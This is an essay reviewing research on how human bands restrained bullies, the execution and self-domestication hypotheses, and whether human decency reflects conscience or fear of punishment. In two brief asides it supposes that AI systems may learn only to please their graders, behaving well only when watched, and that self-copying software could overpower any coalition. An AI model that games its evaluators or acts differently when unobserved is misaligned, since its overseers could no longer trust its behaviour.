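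Phillips, Li and Kendall (2014), in *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, simulated what might follow from such equality. Forty players, using strategies drawn from a pool of 25, repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player always scores higher in a single round by cheating, but two cheats each score lower than two cooperators. In the version with weapons, a player got into a dispute after every 200 acts of cheating by himself or his opponents, and each dispute gave him a 5 percent chance of dying. Over 100 generations, cooperative strategies lasted an average of 5.6 generations longer than they did without weapons, while uncooperative ones lasted 8.8 generations less. The strategy of always cooperating gained the most, lasting 48 generations instead of 24.

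But the researchers gave everyone the same risk of death from the start. Their simulation shows that cheating harms the cheater if disputes are equally deadly for all. It does not show whether weapons made them equally deadly. Some people handle weapons better than others, though Phillips and colleagues argue that weapons kill so quickly that even the most skilful fighter would be at risk if he made enough enemies. That seems right if he is asleep or attacked from behind, but it is less convincing in an open fight, where a bully can be armed too.

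Calmettes and Weiss infer the opposite order, in which people had to become equal before they could safely arm themselves. In their simulation, a band that still had a dominant male died out within 90 years when fights were 200 times as deadly. This result depends on the assumption that the animals would keep fighting as often as before, but most would surely become more careful once fights were that dangerous.

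Wrangham, a primatologist, thinks language mattered more than weapons. Chimpanzees sometimes kill adults of their own group, but he argues that they cannot plan to kill a particular despot. People can use language to sound each other out, agree on a victim and choose a moment when he is helpless. They can then kill him at little risk to themselves, before he has a chance to gather supporters.

He uses dates to argue that weapons did not cause self-domestication, the evolution of a less impulsively violent temperament. The earliest signs of self-domestication are about 300,000 years old. If weapons had been the cause, he argues, some new and deadlier kind should have appeared then or shortly before. By his dating, people already had sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago, while arrows are not known until 60,000 to 70,000 years ago.

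The argument counts against the idea that a new weapon set off the change, but it is weaker than it looks. Wood rarely survives, so archaeologists may have missed weapons that fit the dates. Old weapons could also have become more important as people got better at using them together. Nobody can put Wrangham's own explanation to the same test, because language leaves no direct trace and the timing of planned killing is inferred from the changes it is meant to explain.

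Weapons make each attacker deadlier, while language lets attackers plan together, so each knows that the others will come. Female bonobos dominate males without weapons or language, so neither is essential for dominating stronger individuals. Killing them at little risk is harder, and for that the combination probably mattered more than either alone.

### When coalitions fail

Even under the square law, a strong enough individual can defeat a group. Twenty people who attack together can beat anyone less than 400 times as able as each of them, but if he can force them to fight one at a time, he only has to be more than 20 times as able to win. No human comes near the 400-fold limit. An opponent that exceeded it could defeat the whole band, and if it could also add to its own numbers, as software can by copying itself, it would benefit from the square law too.

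A human bully depends on keeping his enemies apart. In Lanchester's own example of the square law, two forces of 100 equal fighters destroy each other if they meet all at once. If one force can fight the other's two halves in turn, it loses 13 fighters against the first 50 and 16 against the second, and ends with 71. A man who picks quarrels with his critics separately, before they have talked to each other, gains in the same way. He can also share his winnings with a few supporters, so that the rest of the band faces a coalition instead of one man.

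Secret agreement is harder in larger groups. When Calmettes and Weiss simulated 1,500 people who could each keep up with about 150 others, the population split into about ten blocs of roughly equal strength instead of forming a single coalition. The researchers think such blocs might go to war or accept chiefs to represent them. Control over weapons or food can have a similar effect in a group of any size. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that hierarchy returned with the first civilisations because a few people could control such resources, which made individuals more unequal and numbers less important.

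The weak may also decide that a fight isn't worth it. Avoiding a bully is often easier than defeating him, and some dominant individuals are useful, like the selfish Ju/'hoan leader whose hunting helped him keep his position. Wrangham concedes that subordinates may do better under a leader who contributes to joint efforts, and that nobody seems to have worked out formally when killing him would benefit them.

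## Whether punishing bullies made humans less aggressive

If bands killed bullies for thousands of generations, they might have changed men's inherited temperament. Charles Darwin noticed in 1871 that executing or imprisoning violent men selects against violence, but he did not pursue the idea. Boehm did, and Wrangham has since developed it in detail as the execution hypothesis. It holds that planned killing of violent, domineering men made humans less prone to reactive aggression, which is impulsive violence in response to a threat or provocation.

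The hypothesis that killing bullies made humans less aggressive is one explanation for self-domestication, the broader claim that humans lost some of their reactive aggression without another species breeding the gentler ones, as farmers do with livestock. Humans could have become calmer by nature for reasons unrelated to killing bullies. Nearly all the physical evidence concerns whether they became calmer rather than why.

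### From killings to temperament

For executions to have this effect, men must differ in how readily they lash out, and some of the difference must be genetic. The group must then kill or drive out the most violent men early enough that they leave fewer surviving children than calmer men do. If so, each generation is born slightly calmer than the one before.

Killing within a group does not by itself make a species less aggressive. Wrangham reviewed 13 severe attacks by chimpanzee gangs on adult males of their own community, seven of them fatal. By his count, top-ranking males were among the attackers six times and were victims only three times. The male who led the attack held the top rank afterwards. Attacks like these reward bullies, so they don't lead natural selection to favour gentler males.

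Nobody knows how many men Pleistocene bands killed, but a rough calculation shows why the number matters. Animal breeders predict the effect of selection on a trait with the formula R = h²S. R is the change in the trait's average in the next generation, h² (heritability) is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genes parents pass on, and S is the difference between the average parent and the average member of the parents' generation.

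Every input in this example is an assumption. Suppose a group kills 1 man in 100 before he has children, and that these men average two standard deviations above the mean in reactive aggression. (A man at that level is more aggressive than about 98 men in 100.) Suppose also that the group kills no women and that heritability is 0.3. The surviving men then average 0.02 standard deviations below the original mean, and counting both parents halves the difference:

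S ≈ −0.02 / 2 = −0.01

R ≈ 0.3 × −0.01 = −0.003

At this rate, average aggression falls by one standard deviation in about 330 generations, or a little over 8,000 years. Wrangham thinks this selection has lasted at least 12,000 generations. Over that time, even killings a hundred times rarer would lower the average by about a third of a standard deviation.

The example leaves out what a bully gains if he survives. Suppose a domineering man who goes unpunished has twice as many children as other men. To cancel that advantage, the group would have to kill half of these men before they had any children. So the effect depends on what share of bullies the bands killed. Boehm's survey does not give that share, because ethnographers reported executions but did not count the bullies who were never killed.

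Penalties milder than killing could also have helped make humans less aggressive. Del Savio and Mameli argue that people with good enough language could shut a domineering man out of the group's resources without killing him. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown that ostracism can reduce a man's number of descendants unless it is backed by the threat of death. He adds that killing may be safer for the punishers, since a dead man cannot take revenge.

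### Why the executioners stayed violent

Executioners are violent too, so a custom of killing people seems more likely to favour killers than to breed them out. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018), Wrangham calls this objection the execution paradox. He answers that executioners rely on proactive aggression, which is planned violence directed at a goal. A man who hits anyone who challenges him is likely to be killed, while the men who calmly plan his ambush survive and have children. On this view, humans came to combine the low reactive aggression of bonobos with the high proactive aggression of chimpanzees.

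The answer works only if selection can change one kind of aggression without the other. Evidence that Wrangham described to the Harvard Gazette (2019) makes this plausible. He said that both kinds involve the same parts of the brain but different connections between those parts, and that breeders can produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression.

It is less clear who the victims were. Wrangham himself says the paradox disappears only to the extent that their offences were reactive. Boehm's reports of executed bullies mostly concern sorcery, which people imagine as a planned crime, or repeated murder, which may be planned or impulsive. If bands killed men who planned their aggression as readily as men who acted on impulse, the killings would have selected against both kinds of aggression. Men who plan are also better at avoiding execution, so the custom may have favoured those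 who dominated others more discreetly.

### Reading temperament from skulls

The argument that humans became less aggressive begins with fossil evidence. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), Wrangham points to fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which are about 315,000 years old and the earliest known from the *Homo sapiens* lineage. They have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than earlier humans. Archaeologists recognise domesticated animals by similar changes: lighter bodies, shorter faces with smaller teeth, less difference between the sexes, and smaller brains. The anthropologist Helen Leach found all four in humans, although human brains shrank only in roughly the last 30,000 years, and researchers dispute what that means. Neanderthals do not show this pattern.

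Inferring temperament from these changes is much harder than measuring them. Living men with narrower faces tend to be less reactively aggressive, but a tendency within one population may not hold between populations that lived hundreds of thousands of years apart. Wrangham concedes that the changes could be separate adaptations unconnected with aggression, and that aggression may have fallen much earlier, across the whole genus *Homo*.

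Injuries on fossils are more direct evidence of fighting. Beier and colleagues found injuries in about 5 percent of both Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* skulls, though Neanderthals tended to be younger when they were hurt. If *Homo sapiens* were much less aggressive, they should have had fewer injuries. But only 21 of the specimens had any, hunting accidents and blows leave similar injuries, and lighter skulls may break more easily. Wrangham reasonably calls the result inconclusive. He also cites counts in which people fought members of their own group a hundred to a thousand times less often than chimpanzees or bonobos did. These counts don't show when the change happened, and norms or fear of punishment could explain some of the difference.

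The timing is another difficulty. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, points out that early modern humans from sites such as Omo in Ethiopia and Qafzeh in Israel had much heavier skulls than recent people. The reduction seems to have sped up at the end of the Ice Age and continued through the last 11,000 years or so, when chiefs and kings also became common. Rulers executed violent subjects too, so selection against hot tempers may have continued under them. In that case, equality of power did not cause the later part of the change.

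### The farm foxes

Much of the confidence that anatomy can reveal temperament comes from a Soviet experiment. Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and bred from those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into the cage. By the usual account, ten generations produced foxes that craved human attention, and some had floppy ears, turned-up tails and white patches. Shorter and wider faces came later. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. If selection for tameness alone produces it, the short face of a fossil human could be a by-product of selection for a milder temperament.

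In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues traced Belyaev's foxes to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. In 1928 a promoter of the trade supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. The Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly, and some had white patches or floppy ears, so Belyaev's selection cannot have created these traits.

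Selection for tameness may have made some of these traits more common. Among the foxes bred for tameness, 12 percent had white patches and 9 percent had curled tails, compared with 1 percent for each trait among the others. Ears that stayed floppy past three weeks were rare in both groups (0.23 and 0.17 percent). But both populations descended from few animals, so chance alone could have produced even large differences. Nor had anyone shown that the tamest foxes were the ones with white patches and curled tails. Most important for the human case, the selected foxes did not differ from the rest in skull shape.

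Lord and colleagues also doubt that there is a single domestication syndrome. They compared ten publications that describe it and found no trait listed in all ten. Domestic cats have the same skull shape as their closest wild relatives, and pigs were the only species with good evidence that domestication shrank the brain relative to the body. They counted a trait as part of the syndrome only if it appeared or spread when selection for tameness began, was more common in the selected population, and was more likely to occur in tamer individuals. No species they examined met all three conditions.

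A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but argues that these conditions are too strict and rule out nearly universal features of domesticated animals. This objection is fair where a trait fails only because nobody has collected the data, but it does not apply to the fox skulls, which researchers did measure.

The experiment still supports one step in the argument, because the foxes bred for tameness became tamer within about ten generations, and they differ genetically from the other foxes in ways that affect their social development. They changed quickly because the farm foxes already varied in friendliness and the breeders chose every parent. A band that occasionally kills a bully selects against aggression far more weakly than the breeders did.

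### The BAZ1B study

Supporters of self-domestication have also looked for a mechanism linking temperament to anatomy. The leading candidate is the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that move through the body and help form the face, the pigment cells and the adrenal glands, which take part in the stress response. If selection for tameness slightly weakens these cells, it might also produce smaller faces and white patches.

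Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region identifies BAZ1B*, studied a gene that regulates the neural crest. People with Williams-Beuren syndrome are missing one of the usual two copies of this gene, BAZ1B, and of 27 neighbouring genes. They tend to be very friendly and have distinctive faces. The researchers grew neural crest cells from people with the syndrome, people with an extra copy of the same region, and unaffected people. They then reduced BAZ1B's activity by about 40 or 70 percent and found 448 other genes whose activity changed with it.

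Evolution had altered many of these genes in our own lineage. They overlapped more than expected by chance with genes whose regulatory regions carry many changes found in nearly all living people but not in Neanderthals or Denisovans (another extinct human group).

Zanella and colleagues call this the first empirical validation of the self-domestication hypothesis. Their study is good evidence that BAZ1B helped shape the modern face, but they did not measure aggression. The region that patients lack also contains GTF2I, a gene that other researchers have linked to extreme sociability in dogs, so friendliness and facial shape may have different genetic causes.

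When Zanella and colleagues reduced BAZ1B, cells with an extra copy of the Williams-Beuren region became slower to close a gap in the dish, while cells from a Williams-Beuren patient became faster. This result is more complicated than the theory suggests. Wrangham takes the study to mean that neural crest cells form and move more slowly in our species than they did in Neanderthals.

Later supporters have been more careful. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* (2025) builds on human self-domestication but acknowledges that experts dispute both the domestication syndrome and its neural crest explanation. *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs* (2026) notes complaints that the human self-domestication hypothesis lacks evidence and clarity, but describes it as testable. One way to test the comparison with dogs is to search dog genomes for signs of selection,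 and one consortium has already published about 2,000 genomes.

### Bonobos

In 2012 Brian Hare, Victoria Wobber and Wrangham argued that bonobos were a self-domesticated species too. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, which has separated them from chimpanzees for roughly one to two million years. No gorillas live on their side, so on this account bonobos could eat the foods that gorillas eat elsewhere, and females could spend more time together. Wrangham proposes that females then formed coalitions against violent males, who left fewer offspring as a result. Bonobos also have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains than chimpanzees. If the argument is right, bonobos are the closest animal parallel to what coalitions supposedly did to humans.

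The findings of Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, fit this idea poorly. The researchers followed individual males from morning to night, for more than 9,000 hours according to the University of Minnesota's *The not-so-gentle bonobos*. According to Science Friday, the bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 2.8 times as many aggressive interactions as the chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, and three times as many physical ones. In both populations, the more aggressive males also mated more. Unless those extra matings produce no extra offspring, natural selection among these bonobos currently favours aggressive males.

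*Bonobos are more aggressive than previously thought* (2024) states that the researchers could not assess how serious the fights were. Hare told The New York Times (2024) that parts of the self-domestication hypothesis "clearly need refinement", but he stressed that chimpanzees kill one another and bonobos do not. Mouginot suggests that bonobo males fight more because attacking other males is less risky for them. Male chimpanzees form more coalitions, so a chimpanzee who starts a fight may face several opponents. If she is right, the threat of a coalition makes males attack less often without making them gentler by nature.

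*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos* compares 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups and reports that the species differed in whom they attacked but not in overall aggression. Bonobo females attacked males more than chimpanzee females did, and chimpanzee males attacked females more than bonobo males did.

*Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a link between female coalitions and female power in wild bonobos. Males gave way in 61 percent of 1,786 conflicts with females, and females aimed 85 percent of their coalitions at males. Neither the proportion of males in the group nor the number of females in heat at once made a detectable difference to female power. The link with coalitions rests on only 15 yearly records from five communities, and it weakens in some versions of the analysis.

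Male bonobos gave way to females in every recorded conflict between them in one community in 1998, but in only 18 percent in another in 2016. Males of one species are unlikely to differ that much in inborn temperament, so their restraint towards females probably depends mainly on what the females around them can do. Bonobos therefore support the view that coalitions can restrain stronger individuals, but give much less support to the view that restraining them makes them tamer.

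They may also be a poor guide to human ancestors. Michael Wilson, who worked on the study of male aggression, says in the University of Minnesota's *Belligerent bonobos* that the ancestor we share with bonobos and chimpanzees was probably very different from all three.

### Other explanations

If humans did become calmer by nature, the cause may be something other than executions. Wrangham reviews nine explanations and objects to most of them on much the same grounds. He argues that they explain why gentler men might do well, but not what would stop a strong and violent man from taking what those men had gained.

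The objection is strongest against explanations based on choice. Gleeson and Kushnick argue that women preferred less aggressive men, who made better fathers. In support, they found that men are relatively short in societies where women have higher status, which suggests weaker selection for fighting ability. But aggressive male chimpanzees and baboons routinely force females to mate with them, so female preference may have little effect until something restrains the males.

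Michael Tomasello's theory is that about 400,000 years ago people could no longer find enough food alone, so those who shared and cooperated ate better than those nobody wanted as a partner. Wrangham replies that a despot without partners could live like a male lion, which eats what the lionesses kill. Both theories therefore need rough equality of power.

Other explanations for reduced human aggression do not depend on equality of power. One is that larger brains brought more self-control, but a top-ranking male with excellent self-control would still benefit from attacking his challengers. Another is cooperative breeding, in which adults help raise others' children and evolve greater tolerance as a result. Wrangham notes that tolerance varies among cooperative breeders, since male tamarins (small South American monkeys) are very tolerant of one another while wolves have a clear hierarchy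 and fight often.

He also objects that supporters date cooperative breeding to nearly two million years ago, far too early to explain a change found only in *Homo sapiens*. This objection depends on the skull evidence. If aggression fell earlier and throughout the genus, as he admits is possible, the timing is no longer a problem, and shared child care could have caused much of the decline even if no one was able to overpower a tyrant.

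Group selection does not require equality of power either. On this theory, groups whose members fought less among themselves won more of their conflicts with other groups. But chimpanzees die in conflicts between groups at rates similar to those of mobile foragers, and their groups differ genetically about as much as ours do, yet they have not become tame. Human societies that go to war more often also tend to have more internal violence. Groups could instead have competed through their customs, and Wrangham thinks this may have helped to spread the custom of executing bullies. Group competition would then supplement the execution hypothesis, and the explanation would again require rough equality of power.

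McCall offers a newer alternative based on population density. Using data on recent hunter-gatherers, he found that each additional person per square kilometre was associated with a 74 percent lower proportion of polygamous marriages and a 43 percent smaller gap between the ages at which men and women first marry. He left out societies that got more than half their food from fishing, but the same relationships appeared when he included them. Where few men have several wives and young men do not have to wait long to marry, men have less to fight over. He argues that as populations grew, aggression became less beneficial and selection for it weakened.

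This account could explain why skulls kept changing so late, which the arrival of language or a new weapon does not easily explain. But it relies on recent marriage customs as evidence of ancient violence, and estimates of early population density are poor. Wrangham cites genetic evidence that the effective size of the human population, which reflects the number of people who breed, was falling between 200,000 and 50,000 years ago, when on this account it should have been growing. He also objects that crowding does not by itself select against a dominant male. McCall grants that this may be true "from a certain point of view" but replies that density still changes how much men compete for wives. McCall's theory does not require executions, but it assumes that no man in a crowded region was strong enough to take his neighbours' wives.

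## Whether human decency rests on conscience or on fear of punishment

A mild temper does not make anyone honest. Executions may have made men slower to lash out, but a calm man can still help himself to a neighbour's food while the neighbour is away. Punishment by peers could have left people with a conscience, which makes them keep to norms for their own sake, or with a talent for sensing when someone is able to punish them. In a small camp full of gossip, either would produce much the same behaviour. The difference appears when nobody is watching, or when the offender is too strong for anyone to punish. A conscience could outlast the equality of power that produced it, while a talent for sensing danger would stop restraining people once the danger had gone. (Training raises the same doubt about AI systems, which may learn only to please their graders.)

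Researchers call the growth of such a conscience norm internalization. Most people probably have some conscience and some fear, and *Modelling social norms* gives a formula that separates them. A person chooses an action x, such as how much to share, so as to maximise:

u(x) = A₀π(x) − ½A₁(x − y)² − ½A₂(x − ỹ)²

Here π is his material payoff, y is what he thinks is right, and ỹ is what he believes others approve of. A₁ measures how much he minds acting against his own view, and A₂ how much he minds disapproval. (The full formula also has terms for copying peers and obeying an authority.)

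Suppose that a man and his neighbours all think he should share everything (x = 1), and that the weighted cost of sharing everything is 0.3. If he gives conscience and disapproval equal weight (A₁ = A₂ = 0.5), he shares 70 percent in public and, because the disapproval term disappears, 40 percent in private. A man with no conscience who minds disapproval twice as much also shares 70 percent in public, but he shares nothing in private. We can tell the two men apart only by changing who can see or punish them, which the experiments try to do.

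### Conscience as self-protection

Boehm argued in *Moral Origins* (2012) that punishment by the group produced the human conscience. The Wilson Quarterly's *Noble Savages*, a review of the book, explains the steps. Once a band enforces rules, the easiest way to avoid penalties is to control oneself. Because self-control was an advantage, evolution favoured people who could absorb the rules and feel at once that some acts were wrong. Shame and guilt could keep order without police or judges. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Humans Became Moral Beings*, Boehm thinks morality emerged along with big-game hunting.

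Wrangham starts from the same punishments but emphasises self-protection. In *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness* (2021), he argues that an alliance of men who could kill a tyrant could kill anyone else, so everyone had to avoid offending them. Visible guilt or embarrassment helped innocent people fend off accusations. He also explains some moral biases as ways of making one's conduct easier to defend later. People would rather cause harm by doing nothing than by acting, and they are reluctant to harm anyone on purpose.

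Wrangham contrasts two older views of conscience. Darwin thought it inhibits immoral behaviour, whereas the biologist Richard Alexander thought people use it to work out how moral to be in a given situation. Alexander's kind of conscience would let a person cheat whenever cheating was safe. Wrangham leans towards Alexander, since he holds that people should follow a moral rule unless they are confident of escaping the consequences of breaking it.

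But the reason an emotion evolved need not limit when people feel it. Sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, and people who use contraception still feel it. Guilt could have evolved as protection against punishment and still trouble someone who knows he will not be punished. Wrangham allows for this when he says the feeling need not involve conscious calculation.

Conscience also differs from kindness, because a person absorbs the norms that those around him enforce. On Wrangham's account, the early norms served the men who could kill, and they included men's dominance over women and the obedience of young men. A conscience formed by such norms might make people reliable members of a group without making them gentle towards those the group mistreats.

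### Why selection might favour a private conscience

Someone who cheats only when it is safe should do better than someone who never cheats, provided he can tell when it is safe. Suppose that hiding meat gains a hunter 1 unit and getting caught loses him 50. Hiding it benefits him only if the risk of getting caught is below 2 percent. Suppose also that half of the occasions that look safe carry a risk of 1 percent and the other half a risk of 5 percent. If he can't tell them apart, he loses half a unit on average each time he hides meat, so he does better by never hiding it.

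Andrew Delton and colleagues made a related argument in 2011 about people who may or may not meet again. If partners answer cheating with cheating, someone who cheats a partner he wrongly expects never to meet again can lose a long series of future favours, while someone who helps a partner he never meets again gives up only one favour. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021) summarises this argument and raises two objections. The first is that it assumes a world full of people who reciprocate in this way, without explaining why they would. The second is that such reciprocity quickly breaks down in groups, where a member who stops contributing in response to a cheat also hurts the honest members.

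Calculation also takes time, and a person who visibly weighs whether to betray his friends may lose them. Acting from habit avoids that problem. The models don't depend on habit being faster, though. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* (Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez, 2020) imposes the same penalty on simulated people for calculating as for following a norm, and conscience still evolves in some conditions.

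Partner choice gives conscience another advantage. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that even a selfish hunter has reason to prefer a partner who enjoys sharing meat to one who shares only when he must. But nobody can see a motive, so sincere people have to prove theirs by making sacrifices. Selection therefore favours people who seem sincere. It favours real sincerity only if faking it is harder or riskier, which is plausible among people who live together for years but much less so among strangers.

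### Models of norm internalization

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated how a conscience might evolve in people who start with almost none. Members of a group decide whether to contribute to a joint effort (x = 1 or 0) and whether to punish those who don't (y = 1 or 0). Each chooses whatever maximises:

(1 − η)π + η(vₓx + v_y y)

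The inherited trait η runs from 0, for someone who cares only about his payoff π, to 1, for someone who cares only about the norm. The values vₓ and v_y represent how strongly the group's norm favours contributing and punishing.

The formula shows how punishment and conscience can work together. Suppose contributing lowers someone's payoff by 0.6 and has a value of 1 under the norm. He contributes only if η is above 0.375. If free riders can expect a penalty of 0.4, contributing leaves him only 0.2 worse off than free riding, and an η of 0.17 is enough. A conscience too weak to make him contribute on its own can therefore be enough once others punish free riders.

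Internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions in these simulations, but much more easily when the norm encouraged punishment. Norms that encouraged only contributions were not effective. Most simulated individuals internalized norms to an intermediate degree (η). In some runs, a few would make extreme sacrifices for the group regardless of the harm to themselves, while norms had no effect on a few others.

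Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, reran the model with 121 combinations of vₓ and v_y, using groups of 16 over 30,000 generations. Groups with more contributors were more likely to replace other groups, individuals with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce within each group, and half the members moved away every generation. Where the norm strongly favoured punishment, η settled between 0.2 and 0.4 and more than 80 percent of people contributed. But when the norm valued contributing at 1 and punishing at 0.5, only about 3 percent contributed, probably because under such a norm people start contributing before enough of them punish, so free riders benefit from the contributions and have more children.

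In both versions, punishers can hurt any free rider in their group, so nobody is too strong to punish. The models therefore assume equality of power and don't test whether it matters. They also depend on competition between groups. Selection within a group always works against η, because a member who ignores the norm and escapes punishment does better than one who obeys it.

In their model, Lozano and colleagues replaced punishment with fights. After each joint effort, group members fight in pairs, and the one with the higher score wins 90 percent of the time. The winner takes the loser's share and gains one point, while the loser drops one point. When scores could grow without limit, the early winners stayed at the top permanently. In groups of eight, the bottom half contributed, the top half lived off their contributions, and hardly anyone internalized the norm. When the researchers kept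 scores between 0 and 8, people moved up and down in rank, average internalization (η) reached about 0.4, and between 70 and 90 percent contributed.

These results support the idea that permanent dominance prevents a conscience from evolving, but they do not show that equality produces one. In another version, scores faded quickly, so nearly everyone had the same rank. Groups of 24 cooperated very well but internalized little, and internalization fell further as ranks became more equal. In the smaller groups, it seemed to matter that dominant individuals could expect to lose their rank eventually.

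Odouard and colleagues dealt directly with unobserved behaviour. Their simulated people know the chance p that someone will see them, and anyone seen cheating loses his share b of the common benefit. With c as the cost of cooperating and s as the strength of conscience, a person cooperates when:

pb ≥ (1 − s)c

If the share is worth twice the cost, a pure calculator (s = 0) cooperates when the chance of being seen is at least 50 percent. Someone with s = 0.5 cooperates when that chance is at least 25 percent, and someone with s = 1 always cooperates. Internalizers move towards s = 1 while most of their group cooperates and back towards s = 0 when most of it cheats.

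The internalizers never became a majority. They raised cooperation most when they made up about 10 percent of the population, mainly because everyone else cooperated more. They pushed groups towards the extremes, and the cooperative groups then did better. In one of the two models, they also ended long slumps. Without them, 33 percent of the time spent at low cooperation fell in slumps of more than 3,000 rounds, compared with 3 percent when they were present.

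A society could therefore behave well even if nine in ten of its members were calculating their chances of being punished. *The whip and the Bible* (Dutta and colleagues, 2021) finds a similar mixture using a different model, in which a group decides how much to spend on teaching people to care about its norms. Those who learn behave well unprompted, and the group has to give the rest, the "opportunists", incentives. If real societies are like this, we can learn little from average behaviour about how an individual would act if he had nothing to fear.

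### When the other person cannot refuse

Two simple games measure how much people share with someone who can refuse an offer and with someone who can't. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. In the dictator game, the other person has to take whatever he gets. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 37 papers and found that proposers offered about 40 percent on average. Engel (2011), in *Dictator Games*, pooled 129 papers and found that dictators gave about 28 percent on average, though 36 percent gave nothing. The experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that most sharing does not depend on the other person's power to refuse.

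Dictators may still worry about what the experimenter thinks. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues tried to remove this worry in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994) with a double-blind procedure, in which neither the recipient nor the experimenter could tell who had given what. About two thirds of the dictators then kept everything. But Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, changed only whether the experimenter could identify people and found no effect on their behavior. The sealed envelopes and blank slips of paper in the 1994 experiment may have suggested to people that they were expected to be selfish.

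Keeping the money is also weak evidence that people lack a conscience. Few people think they owe a stranger in the next room a share of a windfall, so most can keep it in private without breaking a norm they hold.

### Being watched

If fear of punishment explained most decent behaviour, people should behave much better when others can see them. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. People were more generous or helpful on average when observed, but the correlation was only 0.141, so observation accounted for about 2 percent of the variation. The effect was larger in laboratories, when decisions had real consequences, and when observers were actually present.

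Real observers sometimes make no detectable difference to how people behave. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, had 355 Canadian students divide 10 dollars with another participant. Some wore numbered lanyards and knew that a board would show everyone their decision. They felt more observed than students who decided anonymously (3.6 against 2.7 on a seven-point scale) but gave no more. Lange, Brick and Dewitte (2020), in *Green when seen?*, let people shorten a dull laboratory session by wasting electricity on a bank of lights. They found no support for the idea that people waste less when observed.

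Much of this research concerns pictures of eyes. Haley and Fessler reported in 2005 that eye-like shapes made people more generous in a dictator game, even though the players had been told they were anonymous (recounted in Nettle et al., 2013). The result seemed to show that people react automatically to signs of being watched, and that this reaction evolved to protect their reputations. Wrangham cites a similar finding, about two black spots that resemble eyes, as evidence that moral decisions are self-protective.

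Later research suggests that this effect is small at best. Stefanie Northover, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes two meta-analyses she carried out with three colleagues, one on how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) and the other on whether they gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 participants). Neither found a significant effect. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 216 effects on many kinds of behaviour and found a small positive effect overall, with a standardised difference of 0.117. This means that the average person who sees eyes behaves better than about 55 percent of those who don't, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

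Images of watching eyes may be better at preventing bad behaviour than at encouraging generosity. In *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (2019), Dear, Dutton and Fox pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that the images reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 percent. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), Nettle concedes that the effect is fragile in economic games but argues that it may be real in some everyday settings that the negative meta-analysis left out. However, a field test by Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues, *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behaviour among anonymous strangers* (2018), found no increase in altruism. They note that laboratory participants may simply infer from the eyes what the experimenter hopes to see.

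The failure of posters to change behavior does not show that people act from conscience. Someone good at sensing danger would also ignore a poster, since it can't punish anyone. The small effect of real observers is better evidence of conscience, because a calculating person should respond to them. But it may understate the importance of reputation, since anonymous participants in Rotella's experiment still felt somewhat observed, and strangers in a laboratory can do little to one another afterwards.

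### After the punishment stops

Removing punishment partway through a game is a more direct test. In *What makes a sanction "stick"?* (2012), 84 students played in groups of four. Each received 4 euros per round and could put some of it into a fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. In some groups, members could fine each other 1 euro after each round. In others they could only express disapproval, and in the rest they could do neither. After six rounds the program appeared to crash, and the experimenter said that sanctions no longer worked. Average contributions, in euros, were:

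| Groups | First six rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Disapproval | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| Fines | 3.18 | 0.79 |

Fines raised contributions the most while they were in force, but final contributions in those groups did not differ significantly from those in groups that never had sanctions. Disapproval had a more lasting effect. One explanation is that a fine makes people treat a moral question as a financial one. Another is that people who have seen others contribute under threat of a fine do not trust them to continue without it.

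The lasting effect of disapproval is less certain than the table suggests. The 84 students were in only 21 groups, and group members influence one another, so they provide far fewer than 84 independent observations. In an earlier experiment by Masclet and colleagues, contributions collapsed when disapproval ended, but those students had begun without sanctions and so had a low starting point to return to. A deliberate end to punishment might also imply that selfishness has become acceptable, which a computer fault does not. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether good habits survive for months or years. Still, foragers punish mostly by talking, and talk seems more likely than fines to create a lasting norm.

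### Equal and unequal punishers

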